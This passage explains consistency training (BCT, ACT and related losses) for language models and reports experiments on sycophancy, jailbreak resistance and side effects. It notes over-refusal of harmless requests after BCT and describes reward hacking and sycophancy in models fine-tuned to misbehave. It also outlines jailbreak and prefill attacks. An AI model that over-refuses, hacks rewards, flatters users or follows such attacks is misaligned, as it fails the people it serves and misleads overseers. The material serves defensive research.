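over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that x and x' share. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked that matching activations could work. They copied the activations from the plain prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the wrapped one. The share of questions on which it avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Copying only one layer raised it to 65%.

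They then trained five Google models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | Resists, original | Resists, ACT | Resists, BCT | Jailbroken, original | Jailbroken, ACT | Jailbroken, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
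| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The two losses did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT was much better against jailbreaks. In the sycophancy experiments, neither changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by more than 2.5 points.

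The jailbreak training had a larger side effect. On a set of 105 harmless requests that look harmful, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT. Even with so few requests, the 25-point drop after BCT is too large to be chance. The training data may explain it, because Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form, so every target reply was a refusal. They expect that mixing in harmless requests would reduce the problem.

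Using each model's own replies as targets also mattered. Fine-tuning Gemini against sycophancy on old replies from GPT-3.5 lowered its MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas fine-tuning it on its own fresh replies lowered the score only to 89.1%.

BCT and ACT reached the same result in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations on plain and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the replies became more consistent. This resembles the earlier example in which an image's features moved a long way parallel to the decision boundary without changing its label.

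### Extensions and controls in 2026

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more places to compare x and x': the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on every earlier token, and the hidden layer inside each feed-forward block. Each reduced sycophancy more than BCT did, on average over five models.

On other problems, BCT was more reliable. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks, while the losses on internal states gave almost no training signal. This is probably because language models process text from left to right. Text added after a shared passage can't change the activations on that passage, so there is no difference to penalise. In another test, users rejected a model's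 answers up to 20 times in a row, which makes some Gemma models write increasingly distressed replies. BCT nearly eliminated this behaviour, but all three methods that compare internal states made it worse.

A frozen target can also preserve bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in a known way and then applied consistency training. ACT reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in all 20 runs, by 55.2 points on average, and BCT reduced it by 48.5. But sycophancy rose by 18.8 points with ACT and by 10.0 with BCT, although the BCT increase could be due to chance.

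Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the 2025 results to their starting models. Ordinary models usually answer plain prompts well, but theirs were already sycophantic, so the target replies were often sycophantic too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain prompt in their own example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with.

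Some of BCT's effect comes from training on the target replies rather than from the pairs. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained a control on the same replies but with the plain prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, the control achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in how often the model followed a wrong suggestion. On Llama 3.1 8B, it made the model follow suggestions more often. Tests of a pair loss on a language model therefore need this control, much as tests of logit pairing needed one for small logits.

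### Where the parallel with image noise breaks down

An image perturbation of 8/255 rarely changes what a person sees, so x and x' within that budget should generally get the same answer. Text has no comparable measure. The number of changed words or characters doesn't reliably show whether the meaning changed, because adding "not" can reverse a question, while adding a page of role-play around a request can leave its meaning intact.

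Without a perturbation budget, there is also no worst case to search for and no certified radius. The 2.9% success rate on ClearHarm applies only to a particular collection of jailbreaks, some of which resemble the training data, and an attacker can write others. The pairs in these experiments fall between random and adversarial ones. People and programs write the wrappers without gradients, but Irpan and colleagues kept only those that fooled the model they were about to train.

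The results also depend on where the added text appears in the prompt, a factor that pixel noise doesn't have. Gupta and colleagues placed a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B" before the question and trained models with BCT, ACT, the attention loss and a fourth method. The fourth, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions placed before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention loss removed less than a tenth of its effect. Training with suggestions in four positions made BCT work at the end too, but on Llama this halved its benefit for suggestions before the question.

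A more basic difference is that some additions should change the answer, such as when a user supplies a missing fact or corrects a real mistake. A model that ignores every addition has the same problem as the excessively invariant MNIST networks, which kept the old label after people saw a different digit. For text, though, we can't avoid this problem by choosing a smaller perturbation budget.

Gupta and colleagues measured this by sometimes suggesting the correct answer to questions that a model got wrong on its own. All four methods reduced the influence of correct suggestions at least as much as that of wrong ones. On Gemma, the drop was 1.10 to 1.32 times as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones. This happens because ignoring the suggestion minimises each of these losses. Ignoring a bare "I believe the answer is B" is defensible because it contains no evidence, but nothing in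 the training teaches the model to distinguish it from a suggestion that deserves attention.

They also tried to fix BCT by using the true labels. They kept target replies that were right, corrected wrong ones when the suggestion was right, and dropped the rest. The model then lost less of its response to correct suggestions, but it also resisted wrong ones less, so it was no better at telling them apart. Gupta and colleagues point to reinforcement learning as a more promising method, with suggestions that are right half the time and rewards only for correct answers. Models trained this way keep their performance when the suggestion is right. But the reward requires known correct answers, so this method loses the main advantage of training on pairs without labels.
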